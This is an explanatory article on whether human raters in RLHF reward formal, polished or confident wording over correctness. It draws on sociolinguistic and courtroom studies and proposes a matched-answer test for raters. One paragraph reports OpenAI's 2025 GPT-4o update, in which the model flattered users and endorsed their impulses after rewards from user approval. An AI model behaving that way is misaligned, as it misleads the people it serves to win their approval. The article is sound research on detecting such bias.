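# Register and polish bias in human feedback on model outputs

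## How raters' choices train a model, and when style counts as bias

Register and polish bias is a possible fault in the human ratings that developers use to train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer pays people, known as raters or annotators, to compare answers that a model has written, then trains the model towards the answers they choose. Raters may choose an answer because it is correct, or because it reads like the work of an educated person, sounds confident or looks neat, and the developer can't tell which from the choice alone. If raters give more weight to style than to correctness, training teaches the model to write answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

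The effect of style needs to be measured in both raters and the reward model, a second model that learns to predict raters' choices and stands in for them during training. Raters may prefer certain styles, and the reward model may then give those styles more or less weight than the raters did. A finding about raters is therefore weak evidence about reward models, and vice versa.

### From one choice to a trained model

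A chat model begins as a base model, which a developer trains to predict text across a very large collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences differ, describes the result as a document generator. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on good answers written by people or existing models, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

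Human choices provide one kind of reward signal. Suppose a model is asked at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. It writes two answers, and a rater reads both and picks one. The resulting record, called a preference pair, shows which answer the rater picked but not why. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers who want to tune a model on their own feedback, lists the contents of the record as a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which one the person preferred.

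Developers collect data in this form because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of ratings in mental health, gives this as the intuition behind the method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can recognise a helpful tone on sight, but they may not have the knowledge to recognise a correct boiling point.

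A developer cannot put every answer that a model writes during training in front of a person, hence the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

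Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training uses the same formula to work back from raters' choices to scores. For each pair, it raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the reward model had given the rater's choice a low probability. Suppose a hundred raters compare two correct answers to the Everest question, one in plain English and one in formal English, and 62 choose the formal one. The scores that best fit those choices differ by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Both answers give the same true temperature, so the formal answer's advantage comes entirely from its wording. The reward model may then give some of this advantage to other formal answers, including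 ones no rater has seen.

In the last stage, the reward model scores new answers and the developer updates the chat model so that its answers score higher. This can amplify a small skew in the scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the raters' choices between paired answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The training data still doesn't show why the raters made those choices.

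In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that this pipeline assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the signal when raters disagree. In their experiments on two existing sets of ratings, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those ratings concerned values and harm, and they think comparisons with a clear difference in quality are more reliable. A factual comparison seems to be such a case, but only if the rater can see the difference.

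Published reports seldom give outsiders enough information to judge whether style biased the ratings. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a review of the major RLHF papers found that most of them give no figures for agreement between raters. Even high agreement would not rule out bias, since raters who share a taste for formal prose will agree with each other.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

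Reward models trained on human choices are now used alongside other signals. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, recommends such verifiable rewards wherever the task allows them. They give the same score every time, take almost no resources to compute, and are harder for a model to exploit than a learned approximation. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so the book recommends learned rewards there as a fallback.

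A rubric can cover some of the remaining cases. Its author breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a drawback, which is that the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Developers can also replace the rater outright and have a language model pick the better of two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI judge does. The survey warns that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the model learns, and reports that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor. An AI judge that learned from human ratings may well have picked up the raters' taste in prose too.

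It is hard to establish how much weight human choices carry in the mixture. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* includes the same statement. None of these passages gives the number of comparisons or how much weight they carry.

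OpenAI is even vaguer. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning and does not mention raters. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to data from vendors and experienced professionals and to people's use of ChatGPT and Codex. It does not mention preference ratings, though its wording is broad enough to include them. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate".

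In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. During review, expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to positive results from trials with a small number of users. The case involved flattery rather than formal prose, and clicks from users rather than paid comparisons, but it shows that the weight given to human approval can change a model's manner, and that approval can mislead a developer during testing as well as in training.

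Automatic checks take over the questions whose answers are easiest to verify. Human raters are left with advice, explanation, summary and judgment, where they often have no quick way to find an error.

### One answer in four versions

Testing for the bias requires distinguishing register, dialect and prestige variety. A register is a way of using language tied to a situation, such as academic, legal or casual English, while a dialect is tied to a group of speakers. A person can therefore write formally in a regional dialect or casually in the standard one. A prestige variety is a dialect or register that a society associates with education and status.

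Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right. Weakeners such as "perhaps" lower it and strengtheners such as "certainly" raise it. Polish means fluent sentences, clean grammar, tidy layout and careful word choice. An answer is correct if its claims are true, including any that a reader will reasonably infer from what it leaves out. Raters can misjudge correctness, so a study of them needs a gold label, which is a judgment from a more reliable source such as an expert or an answer key.

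The Everest question has a gold label of about 70 °C. Here are four answers to it.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain and right | About 70 °C. The air is thinner up there, so water boils at a lower temperature. |
| Formal and right | At the summit of Mount Everest, reduced atmospheric pressure lowers the boiling point of water to approximately 70 °C. |
| Formal and wrong | At the summit of Mount Everest, reduced atmospheric pressure lowers the boiling point of water to approximately 85 °C. |
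| Hedged and right | Probably about 70 °C, give or take a degree or two with the weather. |

The two formal answers are a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of an answer intended to differ in only one feature, in this case the number. A rater who does not know which number is correct has no other basis for choosing between them.

The plain and formal versions of the right answer are meant to differ only in register, which is hard to arrange. "Atmospheric pressure" names the cause of the lower boiling point more exactly than "thinner air" does, so a rater who prefers the formal version might be responding to a slightly better explanation. The hedged version sounds less sure than the plain one, but it also includes a fact the others lack, that air pressure on the summit changes with the weather. All four answers are equally polished. A typing error and a missing capital in the plain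 answer would lower its polish without changing its register, confidence or truth.

Linguists can count some of these features. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts from several genres, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the output with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate, and present participial clauses at 5.3 times. It used passive sentences without a named agent at about half the human rate, so its style was not simply academic.

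Reinhart and colleagues also compared base versions of Meta's Llama 3 models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The base models used these features at rates close to human ones, while the tuned models' rates were further away. Raters' preferences could explain the shift, but so could the tasks that developers chose for tuning. The researchers could not separate the two because the companies do not publish their tuning procedures. The study, which covers models from 2024, gives good reason to investigate what raters reward but does not establish it.

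### When a preference for style is a bias

Style can be part of a good answer. Clear prose saves a reader time and prevents misreadings, and a hedge can accurately convey uncertainty. Telling raters to ignore style altogether would therefore discard useful judgments.

Style counts as a bias when it changes a rater's judgment of whether an answer is correct without changing whether it is correct, or when it outweighs an error that the programme is meant to penalise.

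The test on correctness applies when a programme asks raters whether an answer is accurate. Raters who accept the wrong answer, 85 °C, more readily in formal English than in plain English are letting wording influence their judgement of a physical fact. So are raters who accept the right answer, 70 °C, more readily in formal English.

Most programmes ask a looser question, such as which answer is better, and raters may legitimately give style some weight when answering it. The 62 raters out of 100 who chose the formal version of a correct answer did nothing wrong if the question was which version they would rather receive. The same split would be a bias if the question was which version was more accurate.

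An overall rating becomes a problem when the more polished answer contains an error. Suppose two answers are both written plainly, and the correct one scores 1.5 points higher on the Bradley-Terry scale, so about 82 raters in 100 choose it. If the wrong answer is then rewritten in formal English and gains the half point from the earlier example, the lead shrinks to about one point, and about 73 in 100 choose the correct answer. The majority is still right, so a table of majority votes would show no problem. But the formal wording has led eight or nine raters in every hundred to choose the answer with the false temperature, and a reward model trained on individual choices learns from theirs too.

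To apply this test, the programme must state which errors it wants penalised. Few would care if an answer gave 71 °C in place of 70 °C. Without such a statement, raters decide for themselves. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and repeating the question will not expose the difference, because each annotator answers consistently. A rater who takes "better" to mean "better written" would pass a consistency check for the same reason. Ghafouri and colleagues also list surface wording and the order in which answers appear among the features that a model should not learn. They are right about order, but excluding wording goes too far unless the programme has no interest in clear prose.

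Some cases are hard to classify, such as a simplified answer that drops a needed qualification. For example, a cook mentions living in La Paz, some 3,600 metres above sea level, and asks at what temperature water boils. "100 °C" is simpler than "100 °C at sea level, but about 88 °C where you are", but it leaves the cook with a false belief. The qualification is part of the answer's content, so a rater who prefers the short version for its simplicity has let style outweigh an error. If a pupil at sea level asks the same question, the omission does no harm, and preferring the short answer is good judgment.

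A programme to detect prestige bias could end up penalising precise technical terms. A useful check is to substitute a plainer phrase and see whether the meaning changes. Replacing "utilise" with "use" changes nothing, so a preference for "utilise" is a preference for register. But in the sentence "Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air", replacing "vapour pressure" with "the strength of the steam" would lose the condition for boiling. A rater may fairly object that a beginner needs the term explained, which is a judgment about the audience. Marking the sentence as less accurate because it is hard would be a bias against formal language, which the definition also covers.

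A reply in the user's own dialect is a harder case. Suppose someone asks the Everest question in Scots, and the model answers in Scots with the right temperature. If raters mark the answer as less accurate than the same answer in standard English, they are biased. If they accept both as accurate and simply prefer standard English, this definition counts that as a preference and not a bias, because it hasn't affected their judgment of accuracy. The programme may still have good reason to object, because the reply was for a speaker of Scots and the raters may not speak it. The user may also find the imitation clumsy or patronising. Users can judge that, but raters can't do so from their sense of what sounds educated. A programme therefore has to write down fair treatment of dialects as a requirement separate from correctness.

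Sometimes a confident answer is justified. Water boils at a lower temperature on Everest than at sea level, and "it may perhaps boil at a lower temperature" understates what physicists know, so raters are right to prefer the firm version. Their choice doesn't show whether they were responding to well-founded confidence or to confidence in general, so researchers need to check what they choose when the confident answer is wrong. Even a correct answer can be too confident, as when a model guesses, states the guess as fact and happens to be right. Detecting this requires comparing, over many answers, how sure the model sounded with how often it was right.

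### Why raters lean on the surface

Whether a rater can check an answer depends on the rater protocol, which covers who rates, what they are asked and shown, and what tools and time they have. A rater with a reference book and ten minutes will find out that 85 °C is wrong, but raters have to make a choice even if they have neither.

Survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work in which the pattern of responses changed dramatically once "I don't know" became an option. They also cite research showing that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A rater who cannot judge the content therefore forms a preference from the wording.

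A reader without time to check the facts has some reason to rely on the wording. Among human authors, care with prose and care with facts plausibly go together, since both take effort and education. That link is weaker for chat models, which can produce the formal sentence about Everest as easily with the wrong number as with the right one.

Psychologists describe two ways that surface features can affect judgments of content. One is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on qualities as different as physique and intelligence were more closely correlated than was plausible. In a rating task, an answer that seems to be written by an expert may get high marks for accuracy as well as expression, so a form with separate boxes for the two may record one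 impression twice.

Style can also affect ratings through ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency. Text that is easy to read can feel familiar, and readers can mistake that familiarity for a sign that the text is true. Short sentences and clean layout make text easier to read, while scholarly vocabulary tends to make it harder. Formal language can therefore raise an answer's rating through the halo effect and lower it by making the answer harder to read. An experiment that changes vocabulary and layout together, treating both as "style", could find no effect because the two had cancelled out.

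## What studies of speech and writing show about judging people by their language

The idea that raters might reward educated-sounding prose comes from older research on how people judge each other. Since 1960, psychologists and linguists have run experiments that keep a message the same, change its language or style, and record how opinions of the person delivering it change. Most used recorded voices, and most asked about the speaker's character, not the facts. The effects are often large, but they don't always favour the more formal style.

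### One speaker in two languages

In 1960, Wallace Lambert and three colleagues at McGill University studied what English-speaking and French-speaking Montrealers thought of each other, without asking them outright. They recorded four almost perfectly bilingual men speaking once in each language. English-speaking and French-speaking college students from the Montreal area then rated the voices on traits such as intelligence, dependability and kindness. The students believed that every recording came from a different person.

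Researchers call each recording a guise and the design a matched-guise test. Because one man produced both guises, neither his voice nor what he said can explain why listeners rated him higher in one language than in the other. *Judging Personality from Language Usage*, a study that used the technique in the Philippines, explains that experimenters never play a speaker's two guises back to back because the method depends on listeners not recognising him.

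The English-speaking students rated the men more favourably on most traits when the men spoke English. So did the French-speaking students, who also gave the French guises lower ratings than the English-speaking students had. Lambert and his colleagues took this as a sign that members of a minority can absorb the majority's view of their group. A programme that recruits Scots speakers to rate answers in Scots therefore can't assume they will favour Scots, or even treat it neutrally.

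Later work usually sorts such ratings into status, which covers traits like intelligence and competence, and solidarity, which covers warmth and belonging. A speaker can gain on one and lose on the other, but a rater asked for the "better" answer has to combine both in one choice.

The technique has weaknesses. Few people are equally natural in two varieties, so one guise may sound slightly performed. Hearing the same passage repeatedly draws listeners' attention to the language itself. Listeners who have only a voice to judge by may also rely on stereotypes that they would drop if they knew the person.

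### Three calls to the same landlord

Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, studied a decision that had consequences, whereas listeners lose nothing by rating a speaker on a form. John Baugh, who is African American, had run into trouble while looking for an apartment around San Francisco. He had grown up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles and could speak African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a dialect associated with Mexican Americans) and Standard American English. He telephoned landlords who had advertised in newspapers, calling each once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He opened every call with the same sentence about the advertisement but gave a different name and return number each time.

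The table gives the percentage of calls that led to an appointment to view the apartment, with each area's white population from the 1990 census.

| Area | White residents | African American Vernacular English | Chicano English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
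| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

The standard dialect got Baugh more than twice as many appointments as either of the others in Woodside, but the fewest in East Palo Alto. Its advantage depended on who was listening, and the same is likely true of raters, whom developers recruit from many countries and backgrounds.

Baugh later gave the name linguistic profiling to the practice of inferring a person's race or origin from their speech and treating them accordingly. Listeners need very little speech to make the inference. When 421 Stanford students heard one sentence from each of Baugh's guises, mixed in with recordings of 20 other speakers, they assigned his guises to the intended group between 84% and 91% of the time. In another experiment, 50 white students at the University of Delaware heard only the word "hello", which lasted less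 than half a second. They named the right dialect 72% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They recognised 88% of the standard recordings and 80% of the Chicano ones, but only 46% of those in African American Vernacular English, which they mistook for standard English almost as often.

The telephone survey had one caller, who knew what the researchers expected. It also can't separate dislike of a dialect from dislike of the people who speak it. Purnell and colleagues were mainly concerned with dislike of the speakers, since they wanted to show that a landlord can discriminate by race without seeing the applicant. A chat model belongs to no ethnic group, and its raters are judging an answer rather than choosing a tenant. If they mark down an answer in a regional dialect, though, prejudice against the dialect's speakers may still be the cause.

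### How witnesses sound

Courtroom research comes closer to a rater's task, because a juror has to decide whether to believe what someone says. In the summer of 1974 a team from Duke University recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina, and noticed that poor and uneducated witnesses often testified hesitantly. In *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) call this style powerless, because people with little social power used it most. It is full of hedges ("kinda", "I think"), pause fillers, polite forms and rising intonation. Educated men and expert witnesses of both sexes tended to use fewer of these features, and the team called their style powerful. When asked how long an ambulance took, a witness using the powerless style answered, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes", while the answer in the powerful version was "Twenty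 minutes."

The researchers had actors record one witness's testimony in both styles, with a female and a male witness, keeping the facts identical. Each of 96 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness on scales from −5 to +5. Ratings of the female witness's truthfulness averaged 3.70 for the powerful style and 1.88 for the powerless one, compared with 4.24 and 2.86 for the man. The woman's ratings for intelligence differed more than those for truthfulness, averaging 2.57 for the powerful style and −0.23 for the powerless one. Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr reported on the effects of the two styles in a psychology journal the same year, and later studies have mostly agreed that powerless speech lowers opinions of the speaker.

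Style affected belief here even though the content was held constant, but the two styles differed in much more than expressed confidence. The woman's powerless tape contained 73 hesitations, against 13 in the powerful one, and ran about two minutes longer. It also contained 35 intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely", against none. Conley and colleagues count intensifiers as powerless, although they ought to make a speaker sound surer, because a witness who overuses them may seem hard to take seriously without them.

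Hosman (1989), in *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies*, separated the effects of three features of the powerless style. Hedges, hesitations and intensifiers each affected how authoritative and sociable a speaker seemed. But only messages low in both hedges and hesitations were judged significantly differently from the full powerless style, whether or not they contained many intensifiers. Written answers from a chat model contain no "uh" or "um", so they lack part of what produced the courtroom effect. They can still contain hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps", which are much the same in writing as in speech.

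Context changes the size of the penalty. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (1998) found that the effect of hedges on a speaker's authority depended on the speaker's expertise. Order may matter too. Johnson and Vinson (1990) simulated a budget hearing and found that witnesses who began with hedges and hesitations could not repair the damage by speaking firmly afterwards. According to a summary of *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), expert witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence.

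The Duke team also tested whether warning listeners about speaking style would reduce its effect, a remedy that people running a rating programme might think of first. They repeated the experiment with three sets of instructions from the judge: a standard set, one adding that ways of speaking may affect believability, and one that also described features of the powerless style, such as beginning with "I think". Neither warning significantly reduced the effect. With the most specific warning, listeners still rated the male witness 2.76 for being convincing in the powerful style and 0.19 in the powerless style. This is discouraging, though the warnings were mild. The judge left jurors to decide whether a hesitant witness was naturally cautious or really didn't know, and never told them to disregard style.

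### What happens when a confident witness is wrong

Listeners who have no other information have some reason to trust the more confident witness. The test of their judgment is how they respond when they learn that the confidence was misplaced.

*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) describes two experiments with college students. In the second, 103 participants read or heard conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses, one confident and one unsure. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible, according to the British Psychological Society's report on the study.

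To explain this, the researchers propose that people judge a source's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches what it knows. An unsure witness who makes a mistake has already signaled that they might be wrong. In two later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. Credibility depended on whether the witnesses had been justified in believing what they said, and participants relied on confidence only when they had no better information.

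Participants changed their minds because the experimenters told them about the errors. A rater who cannot check an answer lacks that information and keeps favouring the confident source, as the participants did at first. If the programme also hides which model wrote each answer and never reveals which answers were right, the rater cannot learn from experience which model to distrust. A confident model that is often wrong would therefore lose credibility sooner with a regular user than with a rater who cannot tell which answers are its own.

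### Spelling and standard English on the page

Studies of writing exclude the effect of voice. The one closest to a rating programme is *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (2020), by Stephen Politzer-Ahles and colleagues. It asked academics to judge the scientific quality of abstracts that were meant to have the same content but differed in whether their English followed the conventions of international academic writing. The academics tended to rate the science higher in the conventional versions. Unlike most work in this field, the study asked for judgments of content from people trained to make them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

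In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) measured how readers react to a single altered spelling. They built 70 pairs of short tweets that differed only in the spelling of one word, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". After exclusions, 217 people born in the UK gave 9,114 ratings. On scales from 0 to 100, formality averaged 66.2 for the standard spellings and 22.0 for the altered ones, and how careful the writer seemed averaged 74.8 and 32.8. Readers also guessed that the writers of the altered versions were about eleven years younger.

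Some of the altered spellings looked deliberate and others accidental, which helps separate register from polish. When the researchers swapped two letters in "I'm available today", its formality rating fell from 67 to 45 and its carefulness rating from 78 to 26. Readers saw the typing error mainly as carelessness. They rated "2day will be better" as very informal but still moderately careful. People can evidently tell a casual writer from a sloppy one, at least when asked about each quality separately.

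Participants in Nguyen and Rosseel's study agreed less on how much any one spelling mattered than on how formal a tweet was. The correlation between one person's formality ratings and the average of everyone else's was 0.79, but it fell to 0.39 for the difference between each person's ratings of the two versions of a tweet. In a rating programme, an average effect of style may likewise hide the fact that some raters react strongly and others hardly at all.

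These figures probably overstate what a reader would notice unprompted. The participants knew the study was about spelling, saw the two versions side by side and had the altered word underlined. Researchers call this an open-guise design. It suited the study's aim of finding out what a spelling means to people, but it can't show how much weight they would give the spelling while thinking about something else.

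### When formal language backfires

If readers simply rewarded signs of education, longer words should help, and many writers assume they do. Daniel Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to having complicated the language of an essay to make it seem more valid or intelligent. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), he tested this strategy in five experiments, all with Stanford students.

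In the first, he took extracts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and said how sure they were. In the second, he compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. In the third, he replaced long words in a sociology abstract with shorter synonyms. In the last two, he kept the wording the same but made the page harder to read.

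| Readers | What differed | Judgment | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Long synonyms in admission essays | Admission, −7 to +7 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| 39 | Translation of Descartes, credited to him | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| (same group) | Translation of Descartes, uncredited | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 85 | Long words in a sociology abstract | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
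| 51 | Typeface of an admission essay | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| 27 | Faint print from a printer low on toner | Intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In each experiment, complicated wording lowered readers' opinions of the author, even when they knew the author was Descartes. In the third, swapping words by rule to make the text simpler raised their opinions of the author, so the first experiment's result can't be explained by such swaps making prose clumsy in either direction.

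Oppenheimer explains the results by processing fluency, meaning that readers think less of a writer when the text feels hard to read. The awkward typeface supports this, since it had the same effect as long words. The faint print also supports it, though less directly. Readers could see that the printer had caused the difficulty, so they discounted it and seem to have overcorrected in the writer's favour.

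The individual results are weaker than their fame suggests. Oppenheimer reports all of them as statistically significant, but the test statistics he gives for the main effects in the first four experiments correspond to two-sided p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and 0.05 is the usual limit for significance.) The p-value for the first, the thesaurus experiment, is about 0.09. The samples were also small. But quite different texts and methods gave results in the same direction, which counts in the finding's favour.

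The Duke team had found something similar in speech. At one of the trials they recorded, an ambulance attendant called three days "seventy-two hours" and said he was "not cognizant" of events he had forgotten. When an actor performed testimony in this overreaching style, listeners rated the witness −0.09 for competence, compared with 2.19 for the same evidence in ordinary formal English, and found him less convincing and less intelligent. The attendant also misused some formal words, such as "comatose" for a person who had been knocked out, so listeners may have been reacting to mistakes as well as to pretension. Conley and colleagues think that jurors infer a witness's background and punish formality that doesn't fit it.

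### How prestige and ease of reading combine

The courtroom and spelling studies seem to show that people reward educated language, while Oppenheimer's seem to show that they punish it. Considering prestige and ease of reading separately reconciles these results.

In the courtroom experiment, prestige and ease of understanding favoured the same testimony. The powerful version sounded like that of an educated witness, and it was also shorter and easier to follow. Standard spelling has both advantages too, since most readers recognise "tomorrow" faster than "2morrow". We can't tell from these experiments how much of the effect came from prestige and how much from ease. Oppenheimer's long synonyms set the two against each other, because they slowed reading, and this hurt his readers' judgments more than any credit for vocabulary helped.

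Oppenheimer points out that specialists find their own jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. He also limits his conclusion to needless complexity, and allows that a long word may help when it is the most exact one. A physicist would read "vapour pressure" easily, while a rater who has never met the term would struggle with it and might blame the answer. The same sentence's register could therefore raise one rater's score and lower another's.

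Chat models seldom write like the admission essays that Oppenheimer inflated with a thesaurus. The formal answer to the Everest question in the previous section is one sentence of words that most adults know. It sounds educated and is easy to read, so it probably has more in common with the powerful witness than with the inflated essays. Model writing is more likely to be hard to read when it packs many abstract nouns into a sentence, as GPT-4o did more often than human authors.

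### From judging speakers to rating answers

Most of the effects described here are on judgments of a person, such as whether a speaker is intelligent, competent or careful. Raters of model answers are not asked about these traits. Their impression of the author could still influence their verdict on the content through the halo effect, as seems to have happened with the academic reviewers. But a reader may also think a writer uneducated and believe every word. The courtroom studies come closer to measuring judgments of content, because their participants said whether they believed the testimony. Even there, "telling the truth" mostly means being honest, and an honest witness can be mistaken about the facts.

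The rater also knows that the author is a machine. A chat model has no schooling or wealth, so raters can't infer either from its long words or hesitant phrasing. They might therefore stop making such inferences, as Oppenheimer's readers discounted the faint print once they could see its cause, or they might keep reacting out of habit. Beliefs about the source can change how people take in a message. When Donald Rubin played the same recorded lecture to American undergraduates in 1992, those who saw a photograph of an Asian woman understood less of it than those who saw a photograph of a white woman. Knowing that a machine wrote an answer could make a rater more trusting or less. But when a rater compares two model answers, that knowledge applies to both, so it can't by itself explain a preference for the more formal one.

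The task format also differs. Baugh's landlords heard each call separately and did not know that anyone was comparing them. A rater sees two answers to one question together, much as Nguyen and Rosseel's participants saw two spellings. A difference in style is easier to notice side by side, so it could count for more. Seeing both answers also gives a careful rater the chance to notice that they say the same thing and to set the wording aside.

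The size of these effects doesn't transfer to ratings of model outputs. A gap of almost two points in how truthful a witness seems, on a scale from −5 to +5, can't be converted into a percentage of raters who would choose one answer over another. Nearly all these experiments held the content constant, so any difference had to come from the language. People running a rating programme need to know what happens when the content also differs and the better-sounding answer is wrong.

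## How to test raters with the same answer in two styles

To find out whether style can outweigh an error, a rating programme has to vary style and correctness separately. The test is based on Lambert's matched-guise method, in which people listen to voices and describe the speakers. Here, raters read answers and choose between them.

### Writing four versions of each answer

The test starts with questions that have gold labels. Each question also needs a plausible wrong answer, preferably one the programme's own model has given, since raters will see that kind of error in their work. The programme should confirm beforehand that it wants each of these errors penalised.

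Each answer then needs four versions: right and plain, right and formal, wrong and plain, and wrong and formal. Another prestige style can replace the formal one if the programme suspects its raters of favouring it. The Everest answers in the first section include three of the four versions. The missing one is "About 85 °C. The air is thinner up there, so water boils at a lower temperature." It is best to finish both right versions before changing the number by hand in a copy of each. Within each style, the right and wrong versions then differ only in the number, and a language model used for the rewriting can't correct the error.

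A programme that tests polish with a rough and a polished version of every right and wrong answer has four versions to compare, which make six possible pairs. To illustrate what each pair measures, suppose that correctness adds 1.0 to the log-odds that a rater chooses an answer, and polish adds 0.4. These numbers are invented. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the rater chooses the answer to the chance that they don't. In the Bradley-Terry model, they equal the difference between the two answers' scores.

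| First answer | Second answer | Difference in log-odds | Raters choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong, equally polished | 1.0 | 73% |
| Polished | Rough, equally correct | 0.4 | 60% |
| Right and polished | Wrong and rough | 1.4 | 80% |
| Right and rough | Wrong and polished | 0.6 | 65% |

Raters pick the correct answer 73% of the time when both answers have the same style, but 65% when only the wrong answer is polished. Dividing the effect of polish by the effect of correctness gives an exchange rate of 0.4, which means that polishing a wrong answer makes up 40% of what it loses by being wrong. At an exchange rate of 1, raters would pick the polished wrong answer half the time, and above 1 they would pick it more often than the correct one.

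An exchange rate applies only to the errors and amount of polish tested. It also becomes unstable when raters hardly notice the errors, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. A programme should therefore report both effects alongside the exchange rate. It should also check that the effects add together as the table assumes, since polish might help a right answer more than a wrong one.

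Pairs that are equally correct measure a preference for polish, which is a bias only if the programme asked raters which answer was more accurate. Pairs that are equally polished, but in which one answer contains errors, show whether raters can detect the errors. Without them, a small effect of style would be hard to interpret. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used a similar control on three AI systems that decide what a bank should do about a customer's complaint. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. The systems' decisions differed slightly between styles. They differed 49 to 387 times as much between versions with strengthened and weakened facts, so the small effect of style did not mean the systems were ignoring the text.

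### Checking that the meaning survived

A language model may change facts in a rewrite even when told to preserve them all. Priest gave that instruction and had two other models look for changes that could affect the decision. One flagged such changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. Both models had caught at least 98% of the factual changes Priest planted as a test, so a checker that passes such a test can still be unreliable on subtler changes. Most of the changes they flagged were to amounts, certainty, responsibility, or the events and people involved.

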